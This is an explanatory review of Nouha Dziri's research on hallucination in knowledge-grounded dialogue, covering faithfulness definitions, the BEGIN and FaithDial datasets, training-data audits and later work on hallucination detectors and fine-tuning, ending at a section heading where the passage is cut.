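# Nouha Dziri's research on hallucination and faithfulness in language models

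## What Dziri counts as a hallucination, and how well metrics detect it

Nouha Dziri is a computer scientist who studies why language models state things that their sources do not support. She earned her doctorate under Osmar Zaiane at the University of Alberta in 2023 and joined the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Her early work was on chatbots, but the more recent papers on her *Publications* list increasingly deal with the training and safety of general-purpose models.

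Dziri's thesis, *Towards Building Coherent and Faithful Conversational Models* (2023), divides the problem into modelling, data and evaluation. Under modelling, she proposes a training objective meant to keep replies coherent with the earlier conversation, and a method that corrects wrong names in a finished reply by looking them up in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Under data, she traces hallucinations to the conversations that models learn from and builds a cleaner dataset, FaithDial. Both parts depend on evaluation, because nobody can tell whether a new model or a cleaner dataset has helped without first defining hallucinations and then counting them.

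### Faithful and true are different things

Dziri studies hallucination in knowledge-grounded dialogue, where at each turn a system receives the conversation so far and a piece of source text, called the knowledge snippet. It has to write a reply that fits the conversation and takes its content from the snippet. Wizard of Wikipedia (WoW), a dataset that recurs throughout Dziri's work, contains conversations between pairs of crowdworkers in which an "apprentice" asked about a topic and a "wizard" answered using Wikipedia passages. The task resembles question answering but is looser, because the previous turn may be a passing remark that allows many acceptable replies.

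Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, give the formal definition. Let K be the set of facts in the snippet and u the reply. Then u is faithful to K if and only if

there is some Γ ⊆ K, with Γ ≠ ∅, such that Γ ⊨ u.

The symbol ⊨ stands for entailment, so Γ ⊨ u means that no interpretation of the sentences makes everything in Γ true and u false. Extra premises never cancel an entailment, so the condition is equivalent to "K entails u" whenever K is non-empty. Requiring a non-empty subset makes explicit that a reply must rest on at least one fact. The condition does not depend on whether K itself is true.

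In one FaithDial conversation, someone who is afraid of sharks asks whether there are waves outside the ocean. According to the snippet, waves suitable for surfing occur mainly in the ocean, but also in lakes, and in rivers as a standing wave or tidal bore. The four possible replies below are invented for illustration.

| Reply | Does the snippet entail it? | Is it true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
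| "Yes, you can surf on some lakes and rivers too." | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| "Waves suitable for surfing are found only in the ocean." | No, it contradicts it | No | Hallucination |
| "People surf the tidal bore on England's River Severn." | No | Yes | Hallucination |
| "I'm not sure about that." | No | Makes no claim about waves | Generic |

The third reply is correct, and a surfer might find it the most useful of the four, but it still counts as a hallucination because the snippet doesn't mention the Severn. Conversely, if the snippet had wrongly said that surfing happens only in the ocean, the second reply would have been faithful but still false. When the source is accurate, however, every false reply is unfaithful, because whatever an accurate source entails is true. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) makes this point about systems that answer from retrieved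 documents.

The fourth reply fits the definition badly. It describes the speaker's state of mind, which no encyclopaedia sentence entails, so it is unfaithful on a strict reading, but it misleads nobody. Even in FaithDial's corrected reply to the opening question of the same conversation, the bot says it cannot surf because it is a bot, which the snippet does not entail either. In practice, annotators must be applying the definition to what a reply tells the reader about the topic. Dziri also sometimes uses the term more loosely than she defines it. Her thesis abstract equates hallucinations with factually incorrect statements, and the example in the introduction, a chatbot that calls Montreal the most populous city in Canada, is both false and unsupported. The annotation instructions in her experiments use the strict sense.

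More recent researchers have separated cases that Dziri groups together. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) classify each sentence of a summary against a document D and a body of outside knowledge E, which they assume does not contradict D. A sentence is Contradicting if D entails its negation. It is Fabricated if it does not contradict D but is not entailed by D and E together. It is Out-Dependent if D and E together entail it but D alone does not. It is No-Fact if it has no factual content. The Severn reply would be Out-Dependent, and "I'm not sure about that" would be No-Fact.

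They added the extra class because annotators disagree about how much outside knowledge a reader may bring to the text. One of their documents reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest man to wear a green jacket, and a summary says that he was the youngest to win the Masters. The summary's claim looks unsupported unless the reader knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket. In their 2,044 annotated sentences, GPT-5 hallucinated in about 6%, and about another 9%, averaged over the models, were Out-Dependent. Dziri's definition would count all the Out-Dependent sentences as hallucinations, so the reported rate depends considerably on the definition used.

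Which definition is better depends on what the reader needs from the reply. Dziri's stricter one helps readers who must trace every statement back to the document, as with a legal or medical file, because they would look there for support for an Out-Dependent sentence and find none. It doesn't help readers who only want correct information. Either way, her decision to separate faithfulness from truth has held up well. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark for large language models, also treats factual error as a separate problem and criticises earlier surveys for conflating the two.

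### A first attempt with entailment

Dziri used entailment to evaluate dialogue before she applied it to hallucination. In *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2019) used natural language inference (NLI) to automatically score how coherent a chatbot's reply is with the conversation. NLI is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. They treated the conversation as the first text and the reply as the second. They built 1.1 million training pairs from existing chats, labelling real next turns as entailment, jumbled words from the conversation as contradiction (along with some genuine contradictions from an older dataset), and unrelated or generic remarks as neutral. The better of their two models, BERT, agreed with human ratings on 55.3% of the Reddit test dialogues and 49.8% of those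 from film subtitles.

In her thesis, Dziri concedes that this approach was not good at detecting hallucination. That is unsurprising because the model received no source, so it would have missed an invented fact that followed smoothly from the last remark.

### BEGIN, a test for the metrics

Chapter 4 of the thesis returns to comparing replies with their source. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Benchmark for Evaluation of Grounded INteraction (BEGIN) to test automatic metrics. People label a large number of replies written by dialogue systems, the metrics score the same replies, and comparing the two shows whether the scores track the labels. Earlier checks of this kind used a few hundred examples, too few to reveal much about unusual cases.

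The replies came from four models. GPT2-base and T5-base are plain language models. DoHA adds an attention mechanism that handles the document and the conversation separately, and CTRL-DIALOG adds control tokens, special inputs that steer the model towards replies that are less subjective and closer to the source. The team trained each model on three corpora: WoW; CMU-DoG, which contains conversations about films; and TopicalChat, whose facts come from Reddit, Wikipedia and news articles. They took at least 1,000 replies from each of the twelve combinations of model and corpus, and had 12,288 left after filtering out toxic ones.

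Annotators saw the snippet, the previous turn and the reply, and chose one of three classes:

- *Fully attributable*: the snippet supports all the information in the reply. (BEGIN uses "attributable" where FaithDial uses "faithful".)
- *Not attributable*: at least some of the information has no support in the snippet, whether or not it is true.
- *Generic*: the reply is too vague to convey anything new.

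The middle category combines unsupported additions, outright contradictions and off-topic statements. The team tried to separate these in a pilot but gave up because the boundaries were too hard to define. Three people labelled each reply, and the team kept the majority label or dropped the example if all three disagreed. The annotators trained on two practice batches of about 100 examples, with written feedback, and the team checked quality again after every 3,000 annotations. Agreement reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This is respectable but leaves room for disagreement over cases like the green jacket.

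Of the replies, 23.5% were fully attributable, 6.4% were generic and 70.1% were not attributable. CTRL-DIALOG did much better than the other three models, with 30.8% of its replies not attributable. Models trained on TopicalChat did worst.

The team then tested eight metrics of four kinds. BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and word-level F1 count words or phrases that the reply shares with the snippet. BERTScore, BARTScore and BLEURT use neural networks to estimate how similar the two texts are in meaning. Q² generates a question from the reply, looks for the answer in the snippet and checks whether it agrees with the reply's answer. An NLI classifier assigns one of the three classes directly. Every metric compared the reply with the snippet, rather than with the reply a human gave at that point, as is usual, because the human replies were often unsupported themselves.

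### What the metrics got wrong

On average, the metrics scored attributable replies higher than the rest, but they were unreliable on individual replies because they mostly measured shared wording. In the surfing example, nine of the ten words in the false reply ("Waves suitable for surfing are found only in the ocean") appear in the snippet, compared with three of ten in the faithful reply and none of the five in "I'm not sure about that." A metric that counts shared words therefore ranks the false reply first, even though it contradicts the snippet, and the admission of ignorance last.

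Dziri and colleagues found the same pattern at scale when they sorted the BEGIN replies by the average length of the passages each one copied from its snippet, from abstractive (little copying) to extractive (a lot). On every lexical and semantic metric, and on Q², hallucinated replies that copied heavily from the source scored higher on average than faithful replies that reworded it. Q² did somewhat better than the other metrics because, among abstractive replies, it still scored attributable ones clearly higher than unattributable ones.

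The classifiers had the same weakness. They recognised faithful replies much better when the replies were extractive, and usually missed more hallucinations when the hallucinations were extractive. Their overall results were poor. The figures below are F1 scores averaged over the three classes. The F1 score for a class combines how many of its members a classifier finds with how often the classifier is right when it assigns that class.

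| Training data | T5-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (general NLI) | 34.6 | 36.4 |
| DNLI (dialogue NLI) | 25.6 | 27.2 |
| AugWoW (synthetic fact-checking) | 37.8 | 29.7 |
| BEGIN-Adversarial | 45.9 | 41.1 |
| MNLI, then BEGIN-Adversarial | 45.3 | 45.2 |

The first three rows probably understate how well the classifiers worked, because the conversion from their labels to BEGIN classes would have penalized even a classifier that did its original task perfectly. The team mapped the NLI label "neutral" to "generic", but in NLI a sentence is neutral if the premise neither entails nor contradicts it. The Severn reply fits that definition, yet it belongs under "not attributable". The team also mapped the AugWoW label for claims with not enough information to "generic".

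The last two rows do not have that problem, since BEGIN-Adversarial is a set of 8,000 examples that the team made for the three classes. To create hallucinations, they swapped subjects with objects, or exchanged verbs and names, in WoW snippets and had GPT-2 reply to the altered text. They also negated human replies and took replies from other conversations on the same topic. For faithful examples, they kept human replies that avoided the first person and drew at least a quarter of their words from the snippet. That last filter makes word overlap with the snippet somewhat useful as a clue to faithfulness, although the negated replies weaken the clue because they keep most of the original wording. Even with training data made for this task, no classifier scored above 46, while individual annotators had a precision of 96.4% against the majority vote.

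The metrics performed worse on corpora with longer sources. Snippets average 27 words in WoW, 215 in CMU-DoG and 271 in TopicalChat. On CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, attributable replies received nearly the same scores as unattributable ones, and the F1 of the RoBERTa classifier trained on MNLI was 10 points lower on attributable TopicalChat replies than on attributable WoW replies. Length is a plausible cause, and it almost necessarily lowers word-level F1, because a twenty-word reply cannot contain much of a 271-word source. But the three corpora also differ in subject matter and how they were collected, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of length.

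### Why "I don't know" should not come last

The lexical and semantic metrics gave generic replies a lower median score than hallucinated ones, and Q² did not separate the two classes. This may be BEGIN's most consequential finding, because developers use metrics to choose between systems and sometimes to train them. If one chatbot admits that the snippet does not answer the question and another makes up an answer from the snippet's vocabulary, the second scores better on these metrics. A team that follows the scores will release the second chatbot or train the first to behave like it. Accuracy benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining create a similar incentive.

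Dziri argues in the thesis that a system that admits its ignorance is better than one that invents content, because people may believe and spread the invention. But a chatbot that said "I'm not sure" at every turn would be useless, even though it would never hallucinate, so it makes more sense to put generic replies in a third class than to count them as faithful.

### String matching and question answering

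BEGIN covered small models that were given a source. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, studied factual questions asked without a source passage, where answers are judged on whether they are correct. The usual metric, exact match, accepts an answer only if it is on the benchmark's list of correct answers. A system that gives "Jicheng" as a former name of Beijing is correct but scores zero, because the list has "Peking" instead.

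The researchers collected the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions from a standard benchmark, NQ-open, and two of them judged all 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had produced which. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement when its prompt had no worked examples. With examples, it scored 33.9% by exact match, lower than all ten conventional systems, and 75.8% by human judgement, higher than all ten. Of the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected, 50.3% had the same meaning as the listed answer but different wording.

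Replacing string matching with a model as judge fixed most of this but introduced the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. Human judges rejected 86 of the answers InstructGPT gave without being shown examples, and 47 of those contained made-up material. When InstructGPT acted as judge, it accepted 30 of the 47. BEM, a classifier trained to recognise equivalent answers, accepted 18, and GPT-4 accepted 9. The made-up answers they accepted were long and confident. Stronger judges seem to make this error less often, but how far better models have since solved the problem remains an open question.

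### Faithfulness judges in 2025 and 2026

Newer judges have not entirely solved the problem, on the evidence so far. The most direct check on BEGIN's findings is *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, January 2025), which tested five newer judges on 11 datasets of human-labelled claims. The two leading judges, GPT-4-turbo and a specialised model called Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, reached a balanced accuracy of 76.2% and 77.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the rates at which a judge recognises supported claims and catches unsupported ones. The judges were still biased by shared wording. In summarisation and long-form question answering, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared a lot of wording with the source. Across tasks, they tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased the source heavily.

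Length was still a problem, at least for judges that have to split long documents into pieces. When Godbole and Jia made Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B work in pieces of about 500 tokens, it was more likely to label claims unsupported if they drew on wording from different parts of a document. Its verdict changed in more than 10% of such cases on 8 of 11 datasets. Models that can read the whole document at once avoid this problem.

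Judges have improved since GPT-4-turbo. In December 2025, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, reported a small detector, with 8 billion parameters, that outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 on average across 12 tasks. That average doesn't show whether the gains came on the paraphrased and heavily copied cases. Two judges with similar averages can also make opposite errors. On one dataset of expert questions, GPT-4-turbo recognised 68% of supported claims and 53% of unsupported ones, while the figures for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B were nearly the reverse.

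In October 2025, Ding and colleagues found that the detection methods they tested had particular difficulty with Out-Dependent and ambiguous sentences, which people also disagree about. Researchers still treat human labels as the standard. In May 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* described labels from model judges as a cheaper substitute whose errors vary from one example to the next. The benchmark it introduced covers only question answering and excludes multi-turn conversations, so it does not measure how well current judges would do on the kind of dialogue BEGIN was built for.

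## Training data as a cause of hallucination

The models that generated BEGIN's responses learned from conversations between people, who often wrote things that their snippets did not support. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happened. Most earlier work had tried to fix the models, and the team knew of no previous audit of the datasets. Yet a model that imitates unsupported replies will hallucinate even if its training works as intended.

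### The audit

The team randomly sampled 200 human-written replies from each of the WoW, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat training sets. Two students with a background in linguistics compared every reply with its snippet and assigned it to one of five classes, which refine BEGIN's three.

| Class | Content of the reply | WoW | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Supported, and fits the conversation | 24.1% | 16.2% | 22.9% |
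| Hallucination | Unsupported | 19.7% | 61.4% | 46.8% |
| Partial hallucination | Partly supported, partly not | 42.3% | 5.1% | 17.1% |
| Generic | No factual information | 5.3% | 13.2% | 12.7% |
| Uncooperative | Supported, but does not fit the conversation | 8.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |

Full and partial hallucinations together total 62% in WoW, 66.5% in CMU-DoG and 63.9% in TopicalChat. In one example of the uncooperative class, an apprentice who could not find a job and was thinking of going back to school asked what the wizard did. The wizard answered with a definition of marketing, which the snippet supported.

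The linguists also labelled the speech acts in each reply, using a scheme called Verbal Response Modes. Its labels include disclosure (opinions, feelings and personal experiences), edification (objective information), advice, confirmation, questions and acknowledgements. On WoW, the linguists' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.89 for the five classes and 0.78 for the speech acts. On the other two datasets, it was 0.83 to 0.85 for the classes and 0.72 to 0.78 for the speech acts.

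Four crowdworkers then labelled 4,000 more replies from WoW, whose short snippets made the work quicker. After passing a 14-question test and a pilot round, they answered a series of yes/no questions about each reply, starting with whether it contained anything the snippet did not support. They found hallucinations in 74.4% of the replies. On 500 replies that three workers each judged, agreement was 0.75 for the classes and 0.61 for the speech acts.

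Dziri and colleagues took the larger sample as confirmation of the smaller one, and it does confirm that the rate is high. But the two figures differ by 12 points, and a random sample of 200 has a margin of error of only about 7 points. The crowdworkers probably applied a stricter standard than the linguists. Even the low end of the linguists' estimate is about 55%, so the claim that most replies contained something unsupported still holds.

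### Why the wizards strayed

Dziri and colleagues attribute the hallucinations in the data to the way researchers collected the conversations. Crowdworkers had little incentive to stay with the snippet, so they could ignore it, draw on their own knowledge or make up a persona. The original instructions for WoW fit this explanation. *Wizard of Wikipedia* (2018) told wizards not to parrot the knowledge but to work it into a relevant reply, and to make it fun and engaging if possible. Dinan, Roller and colleagues wanted open-ended chit-chat in which people could also learn each other's points of view, and they observed both speakers mixing facts with personal feelings. In CMU-DoG, some workers had to persuade their partner to watch a film, which gave them little reason to keep to the source text.

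The WoW interface may also have inflated the count. At each turn, wizards could read passages from several Wikipedia articles but could mark only one sentence as their source. If a wizard combined facts from two sentences in these passages, an annotator who saw only the marked one would call the other fact unsupported.

### What "more than 60%" means

The annotators checked whether the wizards' replies were supported, not whether they were true, so the audit does not show that most of what the wizards wrote was false. Much of the unsupported content was personal disclosure, which no one could look up. Disclosures accounted for 50.9% of the hallucinations in WoW, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. If the WoW share applies to full and partial hallucinations alike, about 32% of all WoW replies were hallucinations involving disclosures and about 30% were hallucinations of other kinds,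 chiefly unsupported facts. Even very mild disclosures counted as hallucinations, such as when one wizard named a Harry Potter film as a favourite treatment of time travel.

One could object that the audit penalizes people for conversing normally. Dziri and colleagues concede that sharing opinions and feelings is natural, and the designers of WoW allowed for it. But a developer who trains an information-seeking bot on these conversations teaches it to talk like the wizards, and a crowdworker's true statement about a past relationship or a surfing holiday is false when a bot makes it. This argument is strong for personal experiences but weaker for a remark such as "science fiction is an amazing genre", which would mislead few users whether a person or a bot made it.

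### Rewriting the conversations

FaithDial was an attempt to repair the data. Deleting bad replies would have left gaps in the conversations, so Dziri and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rewrite those replies. They chose Wizard of Wikipedia (WoW) because it had the fewest replies with nothing worth keeping. They took all the conversations opened by an apprentice in the validation and test sets, and 44% of those in the training set.

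Ten workers first labelled each wizard reply with its class and speech acts. Only 20.9% of the replies were faithful. The other 79.1% were mostly hallucinations (71.4% of the total), with some uncooperative and generic replies. The workers then edited according to the label:

- In a hallucinated reply, they replaced the unsupported content with content from the snippet, in their own words.
- They added supported information to a generic reply.
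- They made an uncooperative reply fit the conversation while keeping it faithful.

Workers turned the wizard into a bot that relied only on the snippet. If the snippet did not answer the question, the bot had to admit it did not know and offer something relevant from the snippet instead. Workers also rewrote the apprentice's next turn if it no longer made sense. They changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies and 28.1% of the apprentices' turns. The dataset has 50,761 turns in 5,649 conversations.

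In one conversation, the apprentice asks whether the wizard has ever had a broken heart. The snippet describes a broken heart as a metaphor for the intense emotional, and sometimes physical, pain of great longing. The original wizard answered, "I did last year when I broke up with my girlfriend". Dziri and colleagues show an edited reply that begins, "I have not. I'm a machine and I can't feel pain." and goes on to say that "a broken heart is intense emotionally and physically". The edit removes the claim about a girlfriend but omits "sometimes", so by the strict definition the snippet does not quite entail the new reply either.

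A linguist who examined 45 of the edited conversations found unanswerable turns in 48% of them. Half of the bot's fallback replies, which admitted ignorance, responded to factual questions about the topic, 30% to personal questions and 20% to opinions.

The workers had to pass a 20-question test and a pilot round. A linguistics student checked about ten of each worker's tasks a day, and software looked for text copied from the snippet. Three new workers then judged 500 edited replies and found 94.4% of them faithful. This supports the explanation about incentives, since crowdworkers from the same platform kept to the snippet once the instructions required it and somebody checked their work. The comparison is imperfect, though, because these workers were correcting text at their own pace, while the original wizards were holding a live conversation.

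### A critic trained on the edits

The team also used the labels and edits to train a hallucination critic. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on 14,000 hallucinated WoW replies and 20,000 faithful ones, most of which came from the editing. Without any training on BEGIN, the critic scored 71.6 on it, compared with 58.8 for a critic trained on DECODE, a dataset of contradictions in dialogue. The paper's abstract reports this as a gain of 12.8 F1 points, although the results table labels the scores as accuracy. A critic trained on the general NLI dataset MNLI scored 61.1, so the gain over the strongest alternative was 10.5 points.

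The critic's training data may have a flaw. All the hallucinated examples are in the chatty style of the original wizards, and most of the faithful ones are in the style of the FaithDial bot, so a classifier could get many of them right by recognising the style. The critic must also have learned something about whether the source supports a response, because it did much better than the others on BEGIN. But the shortcut matters when the critic judges models that have learned to sound like the bot.

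### Training on faithful and hallucinated replies together

Ordinary training raises the probability of the reply in the dataset and pays no special attention to plausible bad replies. Because FaithDial has both versions of many replies, the team could add a contrastive objective, InfoNCE, which trains the model to tell them apart:

L = −log [ exp(c · x⁺) / Σ exp(c · x′) ]

Here c is a vector that represents the conversation and the snippet, and x⁺ is a vector for the faithful reply. The sum runs over the faithful reply and up to eight hallucinated ones. The loss L is small when c is much closer to the faithful reply than to the others. For example, with one hallucinated reply, the loss is about 0.31 if the products are 2 for the faithful reply and 1 for the hallucinated one. If training lowers the second product to −1, the loss falls to about 0.05.

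Some of the hallucinated replies were original replies that the workers had rejected. The team made others by having a model reply to altered snippets, much as it had for BEGIN-Adversarial.

### Did cleaner data help?

The team trained several models on WoW or FaithDial and tested them on FaithDial conversations. Three people judged each of 1,600 replies, 200 from each of eight systems. They scored cooperativeness and engagingness from 1 to 4, but only for faithful replies. The four most useful systems to compare are all based on the language model T5. Loss truncation is a training method that discards examples that are unusually hard for the model to predict, on the theory that many are noise.

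| System | Hallucinated, according to raters | Hallucinated, according to the critic | Cooperative | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on WoW | 55.8% | 46.5% | 2.97 | 1.72 |
| T5 trained on WoW with loss truncation | 42.5% | 41.4% | 2.87 | 1.83 |
| T5 trained on FaithDial | 23.2% | 4.3% | 3.63 | 2.33 |
| T5 trained on FaithDial with InfoNCE | 19.9% | 1.4% | 3.79 | 2.60 |

Training on FaithDial instead of WoW cut hallucination by 32.6 points, far more than loss truncation achieved on WoW, even though FaithDial is much smaller. Adding the contrastive objective, InfoNCE, removed another 3.3 points. The more faithful replies were no duller. When an apprentice asked about becoming a paramedic, a model trained on WoW replied that it was a nurse, while the InfoNCE model replied that it was a bot and described a paramedic's work.

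The critic greatly underestimates hallucination in the models trained on FaithDial. It flagged 1.4% of the InfoNCE model's replies, while human raters found hallucinations in about a fifth. Its figures for the models trained on WoW were much closer to the human ratings, as one would expect if the critic relied partly on style.

The benefit of training on FaithDial carried over to other datasets. On TopicalChat, raters found hallucinations in 71.4% of replies from a T5 model trained on TopicalChat and 41.0% of replies from one trained on FaithDial. On CMU-DoG, the corresponding figures were 68.4% and 48.4%. However, cooperativeness fell slightly on both datasets, and hallucination rates remained high. Even on FaithDial's test set, the best model hallucinated in 19.9% of its replies, while the rate in its training data was about 5.6%. Flawed data therefore cannot be the only cause of hallucination.

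### Does the explanation hold for large models?

Today's language models learn most of their factual knowledge in pre-training, before developers fine-tune them on instructions and sample answers. Researchers have therefore studied what happens when those sample answers contain facts that the model has not already learned. These experiments differ from the work on WoW in that they usually supply no source text, their training answers are correct, and a hallucination is a wrong answer.

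Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data of Google's PaLM 2-S. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer over many attempts. The model learned unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion. After training on unknown facts alone for 50 passes through the data, it answered only 55.8% of the questions it had reliably got right before. Stopping training early kept that figure at 95.6%.

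An experiment from the same year comes closer to Dziri's idea that models copy patterns in their data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that Llama 2 7B answered unfamiliar questions in the way that unfamiliar examples had been answered in its training data. It guessed when those examples had correct answers, but increasingly said "I don't know" when they had that label instead. Attaching the same number of "I don't know" labels to random examples did not teach it to distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. FaithDial's admissions of ignorance likewise appear where the snippet has no answer, which may help explain why they worked.

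More recent evidence supports the link between training data and hallucination but explains it differently. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts left out of training peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

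They then tested whether the model was just picking up a habit of answering without knowledge. They taught it invented facts about places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes. If the habit were the cause, both sets should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts. With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points and the codes by at most 4. The new facts seem to have interfered with stored facts about similar-looking names. Imitation is therefore only part of the explanation, though this does not refute Kang and colleagues, who studied questions that the model could not answer in the first place.

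Accurate, well-written data can still harm a particular model. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) makes this point about expert answers, which may contain a lot that the model does not know, and proposes filtering out unfamiliar examples. But filtering does not help a developer who wants the model to learn new facts. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), mixing old facts back into the training data only partly prevented the damage from training on new ones.

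Kaplan and colleagues did better by changing the training instead of the data. They kept a frozen copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalized the model for drifting from the copy's predictions. The loss of accuracy shrank from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. A modelling solution therefore removed most of the problem for this kind of hallucination, although Dziri and colleagues had argued in the FaithDial paper that modelling solutions alone could not cure hallucination.

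The effect was smaller on ordinary instruction data. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its starting level. The largest model they tested is also far smaller than today's leading systems. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points out that earlier studies of new knowledge mostly tested question answering without a source. These studies therefore do not show whether a large current model, fine-tuned on replies like those in WoW, would learn to ignore a document it is given.

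## Models as a cause of hallucination

Flawed data cannot explain all the hallucinations, so models must add some of their own. Dziri and colleagues had already looked for this effect in their 2022 audit of the datasets. They called it amplification, which means that a model produces a higher share of hallucinated replies than the people it learned from.

### Do models hallucinate more than their data?

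The experiment used versions of GPT-2, DoHA and CTRL trained on each of the three datasets. The two linguists who had judged the human replies then judged 200 replies from each model on each dataset. The results below combine full and partial hallucinations.

| | Humans | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoW, hallucinated | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| WoW, uncooperative | 8.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 42.0% |
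| CMU-DoG, hallucinated | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| CMU-DoG, uncooperative | 4.1% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 17.0% |
| TopicalChat, hallucinated | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |
| TopicalChat, uncooperative | 0.5% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 20.7% |

With only 200 replies per cell, some of these differences could be due to chance. The standard error of the difference between two rates p and q is √[p(1−p)/200 + q(1−q)/200]. For humans and GPT-2 on WoW it is about 4.4 points, so the rise of 19.2 points is more than four standard errors and almost certainly real. CTRL's rise of 0.5 points on CMU-DoG is only about a tenth of a standard error and can be put down to chance. By the same test, GPT-2 amplified hallucination on all three datasets and DoHA did so on TopicalChat. DoHA's other two rises, of about 6 points each, are too small to be sure of.

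The paper's text describes GPT-2's 19.2-point rise on WoW as an increase in "full" hallucination, but its table shows that this figure combines full and partial hallucination. Full hallucinations rose much more, from 19.7% to 66.0%, while partial ones fell from 42.3% to 15.2%. The human wizards had usually mixed the snippet with something of their own, whereas GPT-2 mostly ignored it. When asked about cinematography and given a snippet that defined it, GPT-2 replied, "I've been doing the art of photography for over 15 years now."

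The comparison uses human replies from the training sets but model replies from the test sets. If the test conversations were harder to answer from their snippets, part of the rise in hallucination would be due to the conversations rather than the models.

### What CTRL does to the argument

CTRL is GPT-2 with control tokens, so comparing the two shows how much a change in training can achieve with the same data. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues introduced the method in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021). Before training, software labels each human reply by whether it uses the first person, whether an NLI classifier predicts that the snippet entails it, and whether its word overlap with the snippet is low, medium or high. The labels go into the model's input as special tokens, and the model learns what kind of reply goes with each. When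 the model generates a reply, developers always supply the tokens for no first person, entailed and high overlap.

The model can therefore learn from hallucinated replies without imitating them later. Rashkin and colleagues estimated that the snippet entailed only 23% of the WoW training replies, so discarding the rest would have removed most of the data. On development conversations, the classifier judged 34.9% of GPT-2's replies to be entailed without the tokens and 72.3% with them. That classifier also supplied the training labels, so the human judgements in the amplification study are better evidence.

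By those judgements, CTRL's hallucination rate on WoW is 26 points below the human rate, a difference of more than five standard errors. This contradicts Dziri and colleagues' conclusion that even models designed to reduce hallucination amplify it, though their results section mentions the exception. It also undermines their claim that data quality ultimately limits even a robust model, at least if the claim is about hallucination rates.

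A weaker version of the claim still holds. No model had a higher share of replies that were both faithful and cooperative than humans did on any dataset. On WoW, the share was 19.5% for CTRL and 24.1% for humans. Many of CTRL's faithful replies were useless as conversation because it copied large pieces of the snippet regardless of what the other speaker had said, as one would expect from a model set to maximize overlap.

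CTRL's results may also depend on the implementation. Dziri and colleagues rebuilt the model because the original code was not public, and their version hallucinated in about two-thirds of its replies on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. In BEGIN, which Rashkin co-authored, CTRL hallucinated far less often across the same three corpora.

### Four proposed causes

Dziri and colleagues suggested four reasons why models might amplify hallucination and left all of them for later work.

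Exposure bias is a mismatch between training and use. During training, a model predicts each word from the preceding words of a human-written reply, but in use it predicts from the words it has already generated. If it happens to begin a reply with "I", the rest may turn into a personal story.

Dziri and her colleagues also blamed hallucination on maximum-likelihood training with noisy data. If the model gives a reply probability p, its loss on that reply is −log p, which is 2.3 at a probability of 0.1 and 6.9 at 0.001. A model that gives hallucinated replies very low probability therefore incurs a large loss whenever one appears in the data, so it learns to keep them likely. The later FaithDial experiments give this some support, since discarding the examples with the highest loss (loss truncation) reduced hallucination on Wizard of Wikipedia (WoW).

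The third possible cause was decoding, the procedure for choosing words from the model's probabilities. All three models used nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the smallest set of words that covers a given share of the probability, here 60%. If the most probable reply is the faithful one, random draws will sometimes miss it. Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) had already found evidence for this in *Neural Path Hunter*, where people judged 300 GPT-2 replies for each of five decoding methods, in conversations based on a knowledge graph. Replies contained hallucinations 40.3% of the time when the model drew from the 20 most probable words, and still 21.3% of the time when it always took the most probable word, with no random sampling. Narrowing the nucleus from 90% to 50% did not reduce the rate (31.7% and 33.0%).

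The last proposed cause was bias the models absorbed from internet text during pre-training. That bias can't be decisive on its own, because GPT-2 and CTRL started from the same pre-trained model and ended up 45 points apart on WoW. They also used the same decoding method, so decoding can't explain the gap either.

### Errors without bad data

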